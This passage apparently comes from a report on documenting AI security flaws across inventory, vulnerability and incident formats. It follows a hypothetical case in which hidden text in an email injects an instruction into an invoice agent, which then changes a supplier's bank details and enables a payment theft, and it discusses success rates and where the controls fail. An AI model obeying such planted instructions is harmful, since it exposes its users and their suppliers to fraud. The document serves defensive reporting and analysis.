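CycloneDX has announced a version 2.0 that might suit DEP-1 better. It lets tools and suppliers exchange threat models, rates risk before and after controls, and describes the controls separately. DEP-1 could list the theft as a threat and the clerk's confirmation as a control. TAIBOM, the research design by Safronov and colleagues, already has an object for a running system, made up of its configuration and code. But the configuration is tied to the model's weights, which Modelco doesn't share, and the design doesn't cover the clerk's phone calls to suppliers.

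### The incident report

| INC-1 | Value | FLARE-AI | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | Bank details changed on 3 November, payment on 9 November, discovery on 24 November | Yes | Yes |
| Harm | €18,400 paid to a thief, supplier unpaid | Yes | Yes |
| Model | Modelco 4, snapshot of 10 September 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Request numbers | Three, from Alder's log | Yes | Partly |
| Hidden text | Stored separately, copy sent to Modelco | Yes | Partly |
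| Likely cause | Injected instruction, no confirmation step | Yes | Yes |
| Response | Agent's payments suspended, bank and Modelco informed | Partly | Yes |
| Deployment when it happened | DEP-1, as it stood on 3 November | No | No |

FLARE-AI suits this entry well because its optional fields include session identifiers, which a provider can use to find a conversation in its own logs. It also has separate ratings for severity to individuals and severity to society, because researchers told Longpre and colleagues that a problem can look minor in one case and be serious at scale. Alder would probably rate its own loss as moderate. It has no good basis for rating the severity to society, which depends on how many other companies let the same model change payment details.

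Longpre and colleagues describe exporting reports to VEX with the statuses "exploited", "investigating" and "remediated", which are not VEX's own. Software that copied the status from INC-1 to DEP-1 would have to translate it, because "exploited" means that an attack has happened, while VEX's "affected" means that one could happen.

### One change at a time

Suppose that after the theft, Modelco updates its model, Alder stops the agent from paying more than €2,000 without approval, or a second company, Birch, builds its own invoice agent on Modelco 4.

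| | Modelco updates the model | Alder adds a payment limit | Birch uses the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOM-1 | New model version | Revised only if it lists the settings file | No change; Birch writes its own |
| FLAW-1 | New version added, status unknown until tested | No change | Revised only if Birch's tests add evidence |
| DEP-1 | Old result no longer applies; retest | New permission; retest | No change; Birch writes its own |
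| INC-1 | No change | Limit added to the response | No change |
| Who must tell whom | Modelco tells Alder | Finance staff tell whoever keeps DEP-1 | Alder tells Modelco, which tells Birch |

When Modelco updates the model, Alder has to revise its inventory and deployment record but keep the model version in INC-1 unchanged. If Alder changed that version too, an investigator would test the new model and might wrongly conclude that the theft could not have happened.

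In Alder's test, an attack succeeds when the agent changes a supplier's bank details, and the payment limit doesn't prevent that. If Alder repeated the test with the same emails, the attack success rate would probably still be about 1.2%. To see the limit's effect, Alder would also have to measure the share of attacks that end in a payment to the thief.

Suppose that in nine of the 12 successful cases the supplier's next invoice is for more than €2,000. If a clerk catches all nine, only three attacks in 1,000 end in a stolen payment. But if the clerk checks payments against the supplier's record, the bank details will match because the agent has already changed the record, and all 12 thefts will succeed. DEP-1 therefore has to include both the €2,000 limit and what the clerk checks.

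Birch's agent can only propose new bank details, and a clerk phones the supplier before accepting them. With that control, Birch may be able to call its deployment "not affected". The same hidden text could still reach Birch, so it would want to hear about the theft. Alder doesn't know that Birch exists. Modelco knows both companies are customers but doesn't know that either uses the model to pay invoices, so it would have to warn everyone who uses Modelco 4.

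The CVE Program has tested a way for software vendors to attach such differences to one record. *Supplier ADP (SADP) Pilot* (CVE Program, 2026) describes a trial in which suppliers such as Microsoft and Red Hat state in another supplier's CVE record whether their own products have inherited the flaw. The production phase began in April and was due to end on 31 July 2026, with a review to follow. If FLAW-1 had a CVE number, a vendor of invoice agents could use this method to report that its product requires a phone call. However, the vendor would have to be a CNA, and Alder and Birch could not use the method because they are not vendors. The CVE Board also wanted to avoid surprising the projects whose records receive these additions.

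### Links that software can't follow

Every "No" in the tables concerns either a link between entries or the retest conditions. Most of the facts can be recorded, but a program that starts from the theft can't reliably trace it to the deployment, then to the deployment's parts, and then to the flaw in the model.

Jacobs (2026) points out in *Vulnerability relationships in CNA and ADP containers* that CVE records have no structured way to link even to one another. A CNA can only mention a related record in the text or give its web address. Jacobs proposes six kinds of link, including "same as", "related to" and "possibly same as", each with a date and, if possible, evidence. Modelco could then link FLAW-1 to a competitor's record of a similar flaw and mark the connection as uncertain until somebody had tested the same attack on both models. But the proposal allows links only between vulnerability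 records and leaves a full model of the supply chain for later, so BOM-1 and INC-1 would remain unconnected.

GCVE (2026) already has typed links in its extension of the CVE format. One type, "subset", means that a record has a narrower scope than another, which describes DEP-1's relation to FLAW-1 fairly well. Another, "not applicable", covers products that were never vulnerable because of their default configuration, and would suit an agent like Birch's if a vendor sold it. These links connect vulnerability records to each other, not to inventories or incidents.

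SPDX may come closest to connecting everything. Bennet presents version 3.1 as a graph of the whole supply chain, and the release candidate raises the number of relationship types from 59 to 76. A tool could use such a graph to connect a model, a service and a vulnerability, though an incident report would still have to come from outside SPDX. Alder's flaw spread through one company's use of another's API. Longpre and colleagues leave such flaws, along with those that spread through fine-tuning, for future work.

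Until the formats improve, the companies could give each entry a permanent identifier and put it in whatever reference field the other formats offer. Software could then find the linked entry, even if it couldn't interpret the link's meaning.

Each link also has to lead to a dated version. If Alder overwrites DEP-1 when it adds the payment limit, anyone who follows the link from INC-1 will see a limit that did not exist on 3 November and may wonder how an €18,400 payment got past it.

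### What to keep private, and what only one side knows

Alder should keep DEP-1 and INC-1 private because DEP-1 describes Alder's missing safeguard and INC-1 leads to an attack text that has already worked. Modelco should not put that text in FLAW-1's "exploits" field, which anyone can read.

To reproduce the attack, Modelco still needs the hidden text and has to know that the agent could edit supplier records and make payments. It doesn't need the suppliers' names or Alder's approval rules. FLARE-AI's design allows this division, with full technical details for developers and only public information for incident databases. Longpre and colleagues warn that any central collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, which is one reason their system doesn't store reports centrally.

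Even if both companies are willing to share, each starts with only part of the story:

| Fact | Does Alder know? | Does Modelco know? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's permissions and missing confirmation | Yes | No |
| That a theft has happened | Yes, once the supplier complains | Only if Alder reports it |
| Which model answered | Only what Modelco's response states | Yes |
| Whether the model has changed since the test | Only if Modelco announces it | Usually |
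| How many poisoned emails failed | Only if it searches the mailbox | No |
| Whether other customers received the same text | No | Only if it keeps and may search their requests |
| Why the model obeyed this email | No | Probably not |

The request numbers in INC-1 let Modelco find its own record of the three requests and confirm which model handled them, without access to the rest of Alder's mailbox. This works only while Modelco keeps its logs. If Modelco deletes logs after 30 days, the record of the first request, from 3 November, will be deleted on 3 December. Alder learned of the theft on 24 November, so it has nine days to send the numbers.
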